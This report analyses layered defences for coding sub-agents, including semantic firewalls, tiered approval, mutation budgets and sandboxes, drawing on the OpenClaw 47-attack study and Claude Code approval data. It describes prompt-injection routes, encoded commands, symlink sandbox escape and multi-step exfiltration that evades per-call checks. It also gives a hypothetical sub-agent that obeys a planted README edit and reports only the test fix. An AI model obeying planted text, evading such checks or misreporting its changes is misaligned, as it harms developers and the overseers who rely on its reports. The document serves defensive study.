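# Layered defences for code-writing sub-agents: tiered approval, mutation budgets and semantic firewalls

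## Code-writing sub-agents and the three controls placed on them

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a software repository (a project's files and their history), edit files and run commands. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests such as opening a file or starting a program. Ordinary software called the harness carries out each call and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Many coding agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. Each sub-agent has its own context (working text) and its own permissions.

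A code-writing sub-agent can change files, and it reads text that strangers may have written. Developers and researchers have therefore proposed limits, three of which recur under varying names. Tiered approval sorts proposed actions by risk, so that some run freely, some need approval and some are blocked. A mutation budget caps the number or total risk of mutations in one task, where a mutation is any action that changes state, such as a file write, commit, deletion or deployment. A semantic firewall judges text by its meaning to detect or remove planted instructions. Engineers tend to combine such controls so that an attack that gets past one still faces another.

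### How a coding agent delegates

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work inside an agent between planners, which break a task into steps, and actors, which carry out single steps by calling tools. In a simple agent, one model does both. When there are sub-agents, the parent does most of the planning and writes a task description, and the sub-agent acts on it. The paper also separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which write files, send messages or run commands. Many approval schemes start from this distinction.

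In Claude Code, Anthropic's deployed coding agent, each sub-agent has its own context window, standing instructions, tool list and permissions, according to *Create custom subagents* (Anthropic documentation, July 2026). Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, can only read. A custom sub-agent inherits the parent's permissions, as well as its tools unless the sub-agent's author lists fewer. A developer can give the sub-agent a different permission mode, but the parent's mode applies if the parent skips permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the parent, without the tool calls that led to it. This keeps the parent's context short, but the parent can't see what the sub-agent read or tried, and a check that looks only at the final message comes after the changes have been made.

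For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to prepare a project for release. One test of the date-parsing code fails, and this parent agent asks a sub-agent to find the cause, fix it and report back. The sub-agent first reads the README, which contains instructions for building and testing the project. An outsider has added a paragraph asking AI agents to change the project's release settings, which have nothing to do with dates. In a good run, the sub-agent ignores the paragraph, edits the date parser, reruns the test and reports success. In a bad run, it does all of that but also changes the release settings, and its report to the parent may mention only the test.

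### Indirect prompt injection

The planted paragraph is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in material that the agent reads as it works. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will open, not to the agent itself. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), project histories, agent instruction files and the replies of outside tool servers as possible locations for such text. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team reports that a compromised software dependency could plant an instruction file that OpenAI's coding agent Codex then followed. The red team also reports that OpenAI saw no significant added risk beyond that of the compromised dependency itself.

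The attack works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The developer's task and the README reach the model as one stream. Success rates vary a great deal with the set-up. The same review cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write and run code, reports a much higher rate of 71.8% for indirect injection, against 59.4% for malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. It tested small open code models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, none of them a current frontier model. In one of its two agents, the indirect attack replaced the model's code outright, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. A paragraph in a README cannot do this.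 The 71.8% is therefore a better guide to what happens when an agent trusts its tool results completely than to the likely success rate in the date-parser case.

### Where each control acts

The semantic firewall is the first control to act. It sits between the result of a tool call and the model's context, so in the example it examines the README after the harness opens the file and before the model receives the text. If it works, the planted paragraph never reaches the model, and the later controls only have to check work that the paragraph hasn't influenced.

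No single standard defines the three controls, and "semantic firewall" is the most loosely defined. Ba and colleagues use it for a model that classifies the intent of the user's request before the agent writes any code, and blocks requests in forbidden categories. They recommend such a classifier but do not test one. It would not help here, because the developer's request is harmless and the problem comes from the README. For tool results, they instead propose that the harness mark all outside data as tainted and refuse to turn it into executable code without a cleaning step such as human approval. Others use the term for an audit of all text passing through the agent, as with TokenWall, the system in *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026). In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), it covers an audit of the agent's reasoning. According to that paper, nobody has yet characterised the false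 positives of such an audit.

Filtering everything the agent reads adds work at every step. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests concentrating on early results, because 12 of the 18 successful injections in its main study came with the first tool result. The evidence is thin, since the paper tested only GPT-4o-mini and a Claude Haiku model, with about 20 runs per condition in at least part of the work. Some of the decline at later steps also occurred because the agent finished before it reached the planted text, not because it resisted the injection. For tasks that involve reading files, the paper advises cleaning at least the first two results. But a sub-agent looking for a bug may open dozens of files, and it may reach a README containing planted text after those first two.

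Tiered approval applies after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one harness in which the user chooses among three settings. In manual mode, every call needs approval. In semi-automatic mode, read-only commands on a set list run without approval, but writes need it. Automatic mode requires no approval. An operator can also attach a hook, which is a check that the harness runs before the tool call. If the hook blocks the call, no text in the model's context can reverse that decision.

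Systems differ in how many approval tiers they use and in what they sort into them. *SemaClaw* (2026) has two tiers. Tools internal to the agent run without asking, while tools that reach outside it, including to the file system, need consent each time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), written for agents that manage servers, has three. Observing needs no approval, and neither does proposing a change, because a person reviews the proposal anyway. Direct changes need approval when they touch production systems. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) has four tiers, which it describes as research annotations "rather than a security standard". It assigns a tier to each tool call based on the call and its arguments, so a narrowly filtered deletion and an unfiltered one may fall into different tiers even when they use the same tool.

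That last choice matters for the sub-agent with the failing test, because fixing the date parser and changing the release settings are both file edits. A scheme that sorts by file path can let the parser edit run and hold back the change to the release settings. One that sorts by tool must either allow both or interrupt the developer for both, and NVIDIA warns that people who face constant prompts start approving them without reading.

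The last control, the mutation budget, applies to the whole task, whereas approval applies to one action at a time. The harness counts the changes and refuses further ones at the limit. It keeps the count outside the model, so a planted instruction cannot alter it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar control in a system that revises an agent's prompt in rounds. Ordinary code caps the number of edits per round before a model acting as auditor gives its verdict, and a rejection by the code stands even if the auditor accepts the proposal.

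A mutation budget is easy to confuse with other limits. *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop* (2026), a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, pairs "diff caps" with step budgets and suggests 15 to 25 steps for agents that edit code. A step is one pass through the agent's loop, and a single pass can delete a directory, so a step budget does not limit the size of each change. Anthropic's turn limit for sub-agents also restricts only how long a sub-agent runs. *MANTA* (2026) uses "mutation budget" to mean how often a team of agents may rearrange its own structure, and there a larger budget is an advantage because the team solves more tasks.

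### The sandbox beneath them

All three controls sit on top of the sandbox, an operating-system boundary on the files, processes and network that an agent can reach. The harness can approve or refuse a tool call such as "run the tests", but once the tests start, they can open files and start other programs without going through the harness. NVIDIA gives this as the reason controls inside the application are not enough for coding agents, which execute arbitrary code by design. An operating-system restriction, by contrast, covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

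NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations, so that an attacker can neither carry data out nor open a remote connection into the machine.
- Block file writes outside the workspace (the project directory), because some files elsewhere run automatically and would let an attacker persist or get out of the sandbox.
- Block writes to agent configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace, with no option for the user to approve them through the agent. These files can define commands that run outside the sandbox.

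NVIDIA's recommended additions include blocking reads outside the workspace, isolating the sandbox in a virtual machine, and asking for approval each time an action would break the isolation, even if the user has approved the same action before. NVIDIA also ranks its access rules in an order that amounts to tiered approval at the operating system level. A company-wide list of forbidden paths comes first, and no user can override it. Next, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions follow, and the system denies everything else unless the user approves it case by case.

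Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, states the principle behind this as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius". The blast radius is everything that one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision, and a warning in the prompt does not change it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) applies a similar distinction to its four-layer design for healthcare. The layer that labels untrusted content for the model is the most brittle, since it works only if the model follows the labels. The other three layers, a sandbox, network rules and a proxy that withholds passwords from the agent, are there in case it fails.

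But the workspace has to stay writable, or the sub-agent could not fix anything. If the planted paragraph asked for a subtle flaw in the date parser itself, the whole attack would happen inside the boundary. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with such manipulated output. Tiered approval by file path also helps least here, because the malicious edit looks like the one the task calls for, so the semantic firewall and whoever reviews the code have to catch it.

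### The arithmetic of stacking

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The usual claim is a product. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of attacks get through both. If every attack that beats the better layer also beats the weaker one, 10% get through and the weaker layer adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through two layers is m₁ × (1 − c), where m₁ is the share of attacks the first layer misses and c, the second layer's marginal catch rate, is the share of those missed attacks that the second layer stops. A vendor's figure for a layer tested alone does not give c.

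*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two gates miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. A gate made of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the 560. A language model judge, Claude Opus 5 (with the older Opus 4.8 answering almost half of the batches), missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both gates would miss 1.4% of these actions, and Yang found that both missed 1.3%. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also missed 10.5% alone, but the two judges both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

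Of the 59 actions that the Opus judge let through, the rules stopped 52 (88%) and the Haiku judge stopped 30 (51%), although the Haiku judge catches nine in ten on its own. This may be partly because some cases are hard for every judge, but Yang could not separate that effect from a weakness the judges share. The results also do not show that text-matching rules work well in general, since the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and build-system cases that they did not target. The experiment did not include actions adapted to get past the gates, so an attacker who knew the rules could do much better than these rates suggest.

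Each added layer can catch attacks that the others miss, but it can also block harmless actions that the others would allow. If two independent layers each block 5% of harmless actions, together they block 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

Attackers can also try again. If one attempt gets through with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 2%, the rate for the well-behaved stack above, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 18% in ten attempts, 64% in fifty and 87% in a hundred. At p = 10%, it is 65% in ten attempts. The formula overstates the danger when the attempts are near copies, because a model that ignored a paragraph once will often ignore it again, and understates it when the attacks improve. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would leak embedded secrets,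 and found that one defence's leak rate rose from 0.4% over 25 rounds to 3.8% over 277. With a constant p, the rate would have stayed roughly flat. In the same study, stacking several defences that all relied on the model did not stop the leaks, but the worst leak scored only 0.10 on the severity scale, compared with 0.9 or more for single defences of that kind. An ordinary output filter stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.

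A mutation budget appears in neither formula. It limits how much the sub-agent can change but does not lower the chance of an attack. The sub-agent can read two hundred files, any of which may carry planted text, without using any of its budget. Suppose the budget is three file writes and the legitimate fix needs two. A planted instruction to rewrite forty files is then stopped after one write, but the single planted edit to the release settings fits within the budget. A budget that weights writes by risk would do better if it gave the settings edit a weight greater than the whole budget. However, someone must first judge that release settings are dangerous, and tiered approval requires the same judgement.

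### How to score a defence

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies define success differently. Ba and colleagues check the state of the machine after each attempt, because an agent can output a refusal and still execute the code. They record a success whenever the system has changed, and only an attempt when the agent agrees but nothing changes.

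Escalating to a human raises a similar problem for tiered approval. One judge in Yang's study, recorded as GPT-5.5, often answered that a person should review the action. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those answers count as catches, and 9.8% if they do not. The correct figure depends on what the reviewer would have done, and Yang had no data on that.

A harness that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions or texts that a control wrongly blocks. Even a 1% false positive rate gives a task of a hundred harmless calls a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. When attacks are rare, a firewall's false alarms can also outnumber them. If one text in a thousand carries an injection, a firewall with a 1% false positive rate raises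 about ten false alarms for each actual injection.

Careful evaluations therefore also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the defence. They need to score completion separately from safety. Jarmak cites a 6,560-trial experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2026), which tested 20 combinations of harness and model on tasks with built-in risks. Signs of unsafe behaviour appeared in 68.0% of the runs, and in 66.2% of the runs the agent both behaved unsafely and finished the task. The sub-agent that fixes the date parser and changes the release settings belongs in that second group, and its work would still pass a test suite.

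## A four-layer approval stack on OpenClaw, tested with 47 attacks

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and works with models from many companies. It can run shell commands and read, write and edit files, so it can serve as a coding agent, although many people use it as a personal assistant. It started as a hobby project in late 2025, and IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, notes that it launched with limited security controls. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (March 2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues added a tiered approval stack to OpenClaw and counted how many attacks got through with and without it. The study is mainly useful because it tested six models with the same stack, so readers can work out a marginal catch rate for each model.

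### The four layers

The stack puts each tool call that a model proposes through four checks, in order, before the call runs. It never examines the README or web page that may have prompted the call.

The stack first checks an allowlist of commands that Shan and colleagues regard as safe, such as showing a repository's status, listing or printing files, and running a project's tests. A command on the list skips the remaining checks unless it touches a sensitive path. This keeps routine work fast, but a test command runs whatever code the project contains, including code the sub-agent just wrote.

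The semantic judge then looks for commands whose purpose is hidden, for example by encoded text or by code assembled at run time. It can be a set of hand-written rules or a call to another language model, and it fails closed, so the command does not run if the judge times out. The judge checks the command after the model has read the planted text and written the command, so despite its name it is not the kind of semantic firewall that examines the README in the date-parser case.

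Pattern matching compares the call with a library of text patterns for known kinds of attack, including sending data out, reading credentials, gaining administrator rights, deleting files in bulk and tampering with software dependencies. Shan and colleagues took these categories from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE.

The sandbox guard comes last and confines high-risk tools to the workspace, classifying any operation outside it as critical. In the experiment, the sandbox was a designated directory, not an operating-system boundary.

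The stack combines the signals from all four layers to assign each call one of four risk levels. It lets low-risk calls run at once and refuses critical ones by default. For medium and high risk, the outcome depends on the operator's chosen policy. The strict policy requires human approval from medium risk upwards and the standard policy from high risk upwards, while the permissive policy intervenes only on critical calls. When a call needs approval, the agent waits, and the stack refuses the call if nobody answers in time.

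In the date-parser example, the outcome would depend on how the stack rated the edit to the release settings. The example patterns Shan and colleagues print cover things like private keys, scheduled jobs and uploads. None would match an ordinary edit to a project's settings file, so the stack would probably rate the edit as low risk and let it run even under the strict policy.

### The 47 scenarios

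Shan and colleagues wrote 47 attack scenarios in six categories:

- evasion and obfuscation (8)
- sandbox boundaries (7)
- indirect prompt injection (1)
- supply chain attacks and misuse of trusted tools (11)
- attacks on resources and on the agent's memory (7)
- privilege escalation and excessive access (13)

In most of the attack scenarios, the prompt itself asks for the dangerous action, as if the user wanted it. Only one scenario hides its instructions in a file that the agent reads. For a sub-agent, most of these attacks are therefore more like a bad task description from the parent than a bad README.

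The six models, listed in the table below, each came from a different company. Each scenario could run for up to three turns, because an agent that refuses at first may still act after a follow-up. In baseline mode, only the model's own refusals and OpenClaw's basic permission system could stop an attack. Defended mode added the stack, set to its strict policy. To protect the test computer, the researchers intercepted network requests and redirected writes aimed at system directories, so some of the attacks counted as successes were attempts that would have worked without these safeguards.

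The defence rate is the share of the 47 scenarios in which either the model refused or the stack blocked the attack. The table gives the published rates and the counts behind them. The marginal catch rate is the number of newly blocked attacks divided by the number that got through at baseline.

| Model | Defence rate without the stack | Defence rate with the stack | Attacks let through at baseline | Newly blocked with the stack | Marginal catch rate |
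|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 36 | 1 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 39 | 1 | 3% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the stack. Without the stack, Claude blocked 31 more scenarios than DeepSeek, while adding the stack blocked at most eight more for any model. Across all six models, the stack stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that reached it, or 11.5%.

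### Why the stack adds so little behind a weak model

Shan and colleagues conclude that models with moderate built-in security gain most from the stack. That fits GPT 5.3 Codex but not Qwen3 Max. Qwen's baseline security is between GPT's and Claude's, but adding the stack blocked only two more attacks.

If the stack and the model failed independently, the marginal catch rate would be about the same behind every model. At the overall rate of 11.5%, the stack would have stopped about one attack behind Claude and four or five behind DeepSeek, but it stopped four behind Claude and one behind DeepSeek. The counts are small, but chance in the selection of scenarios is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The exact 95% interval for Claude's rate runs from about 16% to 84%, and DeepSeek's interval ends below 14%.

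Part of the explanation is that the stack detects few attacks. Shan and colleagues label 20 of their 47 scenarios as critical, 16 as high risk, 9 as medium and 2 as low. Under the strict policy, a stack that gave the dangerous calls those same ratings would stop 45 scenarios, whichever model proposed them. With DeepSeek, the model and the stack together stopped nine. The stack must therefore have rated most of the dangerous calls as low risk, and a low-risk call runs under every policy, however strict. This follows from the design, which lets a call run if it matches no rule.

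This weakness is harder to see with a cautious model, which leaves few attacks for the stack to catch. Catching four attacks stops half of the eight that Claude let through, but it would stop only about a tenth of the 39 that DeepSeek let through.

That still doesn't explain why the number of catches fell from four to one. The stack stopped eight attacks that GPT 5.3 Codex had let through, but it added only one block behind DeepSeek. If the stack stops the same scenarios whatever the model, DeepSeek must have refused at least seven of those eight attacks on its own. DeepSeek refused only eight attacks in all, so nearly all its refusals would have been of attacks that GPT was willing to carry out, even though GPT refused almost three times as many. That is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence.

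It seems more likely that the stack's input changed with the model, because the stack rates commands, not scenarios, and each model writes its own commands. Shan and colleagues report that Claude and Qwen could decode disguised commands and recognise their purpose, while DeepSeek ran all three encoded attacks in both modes. The stack's patterns have something to match when a model writes a command out in plain text, but may not when it passes the disguised form straight to the shell.

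Random variation may also have contributed. The baseline and defended results come from separate runs, Shan and colleagues report no repeats, and GPT's behaviour in at least one scenario changed between the two modes. The model could have happened to refuse some of the newly blocked attacks in the defended run.

Whatever the mix of causes, the marginal catch rate depends on the model as well as the stack. Someone who applied the 50% rate measured with Claude to DeepSeek would expect 41.5% of attacks to get past both the model and the stack, but 80.9% did. This matters for delegation because a parent agent in OpenClaw can start a sub-agent on a different model from its own. A developer who tests the stack with a strong model and then runs the sub-agents on a cheaper one may lose most of the stack's benefit.

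### Sandbox escape and the planted file

Shan and colleagues single out sandbox escape, meaning access to files outside the workspace, as the most serious weakness, although another category had a lower average defence rate. The average was 17% for sandbox escape and 8% for that category, compared with 61% for credential theft and data exfiltration. Claude had the best rate against sandbox escape, at 33%. The sandbox escape figures come from only three scenarios, which try to leave the workspace through a relative path, an absolute path and a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). With six models, that makes 18 trials, so the 17% average corresponds to three blocked attacks.

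It is unclear whether the 17% includes the added stack. The abstract presents it as a weakness of OpenClaw on its own, but the discussion attributes higher rates in other categories partly to the stack's patterns. The average over all scenarios and models was 44.7% without the stack and 51.1% with it, but *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) wrongly gives 17% as the average over all 47 scenarios.

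The models did badly on sandbox escape because reading a file is an ordinary request, and nothing in the path looks malicious. The patterns can match some relative paths, but they can't show where a symbolic link leads, because that information is in the file system and not in the text of the call. The sandbox guard should have covered all three cases, since it classes every operation outside the workspace as critical. Shan and colleagues don't explain why it fell short. They also don't break the results down by layer, so readers can't tell which layer stopped which attack, or whether the guard stopped any. Their account of the experimental set-up describes the stack only as pattern matching.

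They recommend running the agent in a container or virtual machine and having the operating system control file access. NVIDIA's guidance is similar. An operating-system boundary applies to the file a process opens, regardless of how the command spells the path.

The only indirect injection scenario is the closest match to the date-parser case. The researchers asked the agent to summarise a file containing text that told it to send the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused in both modes, GPT's behaviour varied, and Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instructions in both modes. The stack made no difference for those last three models, even though its pattern library includes a rule for this general kind of upload. Shan and colleagues do not say why the rule failed. One scenario is not enough to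 estimate a rate, but it illustrates a limit of checking only the call. The stack has no record of where an instruction came from, so it treats a command planted by a stranger like one the developer requested.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey from May 2026, also lists encoded commands and sandbox escape as gaps in this stack. It summarises the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

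### Harm spread over several calls

The stack checks each tool call separately and keeps no record of earlier calls. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses attacks whose individual steps look harmless. One of their scenarios splits a malicious operation into several steps, none of which matches a pattern by itself.

A sub-agent looking for a bug may have good reason to open a settings file that happens to contain a password, write a temporary file, or contact a server to download a package. If it does all three during one task, it may have sent the password to a stranger. The stack in effect assigns each action a risk and lets a sequence run as long as every action's risk stays below a threshold. But the harm depends on the whole sequence, and it can be large even when the risk of each action is small.

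Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the stack would have to require approval for ordinary reads and writes to interrupt the chain, and the reviewer would still see only one request at a time. A better check would need some memory of the task, such as a record that the sub-agent has read a secret and should no longer open network connections. Shan and colleagues leave detecting multi-step attacks to future work.

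Their resource attacks raise the same problem in a simpler form. In one scenario, the agent endlessly copies files back and forth. Each copy is legitimate, and the damage comes only from repetition. A mutation budget would stop this, but not the theft of the password, which needs very few changes.

A larger test from April 2026 suggests that OpenClaw itself is also weakest at stopping these quiet early steps. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 test cases with GPT-5.4 mini and again with Kimi K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw was poor at stopping reconnaissance and discovery, in which an attacker learns what is on the machine. With GPT-5.4 mini, it was better at stopping code execution and abuse of access controls. Commands that inspect a system resemble normal work, and they help an attacker prepare the later stages of an attack.

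The chain can also outlast a single session. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes but does not test a plausible case in which manipulated text steers a tool call and the result stays in the agent's workspace. An automated routine then picks it up and repeats the behaviour without anyone reviewing it. Even a check with a full record of the current session would miss the connection.

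### Patterns, approvers and harmless tasks

Shan and colleagues say their pattern library has 35 patterns in their introduction and in the description of the experiment, but more than 55 in the description of the architecture. They probably tested 35. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* repeats the higher number. The discrepancy matters because the results depend on which calls the patterns recognise. Shan and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check.

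The stack relies on human approval, but Shan and colleagues measured no human decisions and leave trials with real operators to future work. Unanswered requests are refused, so the defended results probably count every call held for approval as a block, although the researchers don't say so. A real developer would approve some of those calls, so the true benefit may be smaller than 18 new blocks. The same problem arises with the judge in Yang's study that often deferred to a person.

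The study also has no set of harmless tasks and reports no false positive rate. Two scenarios give the agent simple jobs, reading a file and replacing some text, but they test whether the agent does more than the job requires, not whether the stack interferes with the job. The only overhead reported is time. Pattern matching took less than 50 milliseconds per call, compared with two to five seconds per turn for the model itself. These figures exclude the wait for human approval. Shan and colleagues tested only the strict policy, which is the most likely to interrupt ordinary work.

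None of the attacks was adaptive. Shan and colleagues describe a sophisticated attacker who combines several techniques, but the 47 scenarios were a fixed list, and nobody revised an attack after the stack blocked it. The three turns per scenario gave the agent more chances to act but did not let an attacker learn from failure. Shan and colleagues accept that new attacks, or variations on old ones, can get past the patterns entirely. An attacker could also study the rules in advance because the code is public. The 91.5% for Claude therefore measures performance against known attacks, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

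The software has also changed. Yang's study of stacked gates used Claude Opus 5, a successor to Opus 4.6. *Safer Than YOLO*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, suggests GPT-5.5 for reviewing commands, two versions after GPT 5.3 Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, and OpenClaw reached version 2.0 at the end of August 2026. Shan and colleagues warn that their rates may not hold for later versions of the models. The marginal catch rates are even less likely to hold, because they depend on exactly which attacks a model lets through.

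### OpenClaw's own approvals and its sub-agents

Shan and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because, in their words, it "lacks built-in security constraints". That is too strong as a description of the current software. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation sets out five modes for commands on the user's machine:

- Deny blocks all such commands.
- Allowlist runs only the commands on a list.
- Ask runs the listed commands and asks a person about the rest.
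- Auto sends the rest to a reviewing model first.
- Full runs everything without asking.

The claim is more accurate for the default settings. Another edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* states that commands run without approval unless the user tightens the rules. The documentation is undated, and some of these modes may be newer than the version that Shan and colleagues tested.

Auto mode resembles the stack that Shan and colleagues built, with an allowlist, a judge and a person in turn. But their stack runs any call that matches no rule, whereas auto mode sends an unmatched command to the reviewing model, which may allow it once if the risk is low. If the model reaches no clear verdict, times out or finds instructions aimed at it in the command, a person decides. This addresses the main reason the tested stack caught so little, but it requires more reviews. Auto mode is optional, and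 *Safer Than YOLO* gives no catch rate or false positive rate for it.

The reviewer still judges one command at a time. OpenClaw gives it the command and its arguments, the working directory, the names of the environment variables, the host and an automatic analysis of the command's structure. These inputs include nothing about earlier calls, so an attack split into several ordinary steps remains hard to detect.

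OpenClaw also ties each approval to the exact command. If the agent changes the command after asking, OpenClaw rejects it. For scripts, it tries to identify the file that will run and refuses to run it if the file changes after approval. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, not as a read-only policy for files. An approved command can change any file that the machine or sandbox permissions allow.

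Shan and colleagues did not test sub-agents. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent runs in its own session and reports back to the agent that started it, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*. By default it has no tools for sending messages or managing other sessions, and the sandbox is optional. A developer can also restrict each sub-agent's tools. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) counts these restrictions and the user's permission settings as only a partial check on privileges. It compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a variant that has 8 of the 11 system-level defences the paper lists, and notes that part of SeClaw's security comes from offering fewer features.

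OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.1 did not apply an agent's sandbox to the agents it started. An attacker who controlled a sandboxed session could therefore start a child agent with no sandbox. The entry rates the flaw as high severity (7.7 out of 10). Besides passing on the parent's setting, OpenClaw has an option that refuses to start a sub-agent unless it will run in a sandbox. A stack that rates each call separately could have stopped this attack only by treating the request to start the child as dangerous, since every later command would have run outside the sandbox.

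## Claude Code: permission prompts, sandbox and automated approval

Anthropic has data from Claude Code on how people answer requests for approval, which Shan and colleagues did not test. Claude Code began with human approval as its main control. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, and then a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It added both largely because users were approving nearly everything.

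### Prompts that people stopped reading

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that this seemed workable because the average user is a developer, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks, approval fatigue set in. The more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each. Usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts.

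Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. But there are other signs of it. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse when they stop to read. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

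The August post also reports an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would, so developers may refuse more often overall. The decline over a session is harder to explain that way, and it fits the accounts of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described giving up on reviews because of fatigue, time pressure and too much information.

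According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes off course. Anthropic doubts that this approach will last as agents write more complicated commands, especially in systems with several agents. A developer who receives only a sub-agent's final message can see little of its work.

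### The sandbox

Anthropic's first remedy was to run commands in a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can read files, but it can write only inside the workspace and has no network access by default. These limits apply whatever the command does, so Claude Code can run most commands there without asking, which reduced permission prompts by 84%.

It is less clear whether that restored people's attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. This result depends on the fatigue assumed in the simulation. Claude Code's 97% approval rate dates from after the sandbox was introduced, but the sandbox is optional and Anthropic does not separate users who had turned it on from those who had not.

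The sandbox also takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can therefore get a command run outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran the whole agent in a virtual machine and had no process that could grant exceptions.

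Some failures happened before either control applied. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest, Claude Code loaded a hook from the project's settings file at start-up. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user accepts. NVIDIA says an agent should never be able to write configuration files of this kind.

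### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode came out on March 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and a middle course between constant prompts and none. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes decisions that would otherwise fall to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action:

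- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
- Writes and edits inside the project directory also run without review, on the reasoning that a developer can inspect them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine and requests to start a sub-agent.

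A user or company can set firmer limits with rules that deny an action or require a prompt for it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that these rules apply before the classifier.

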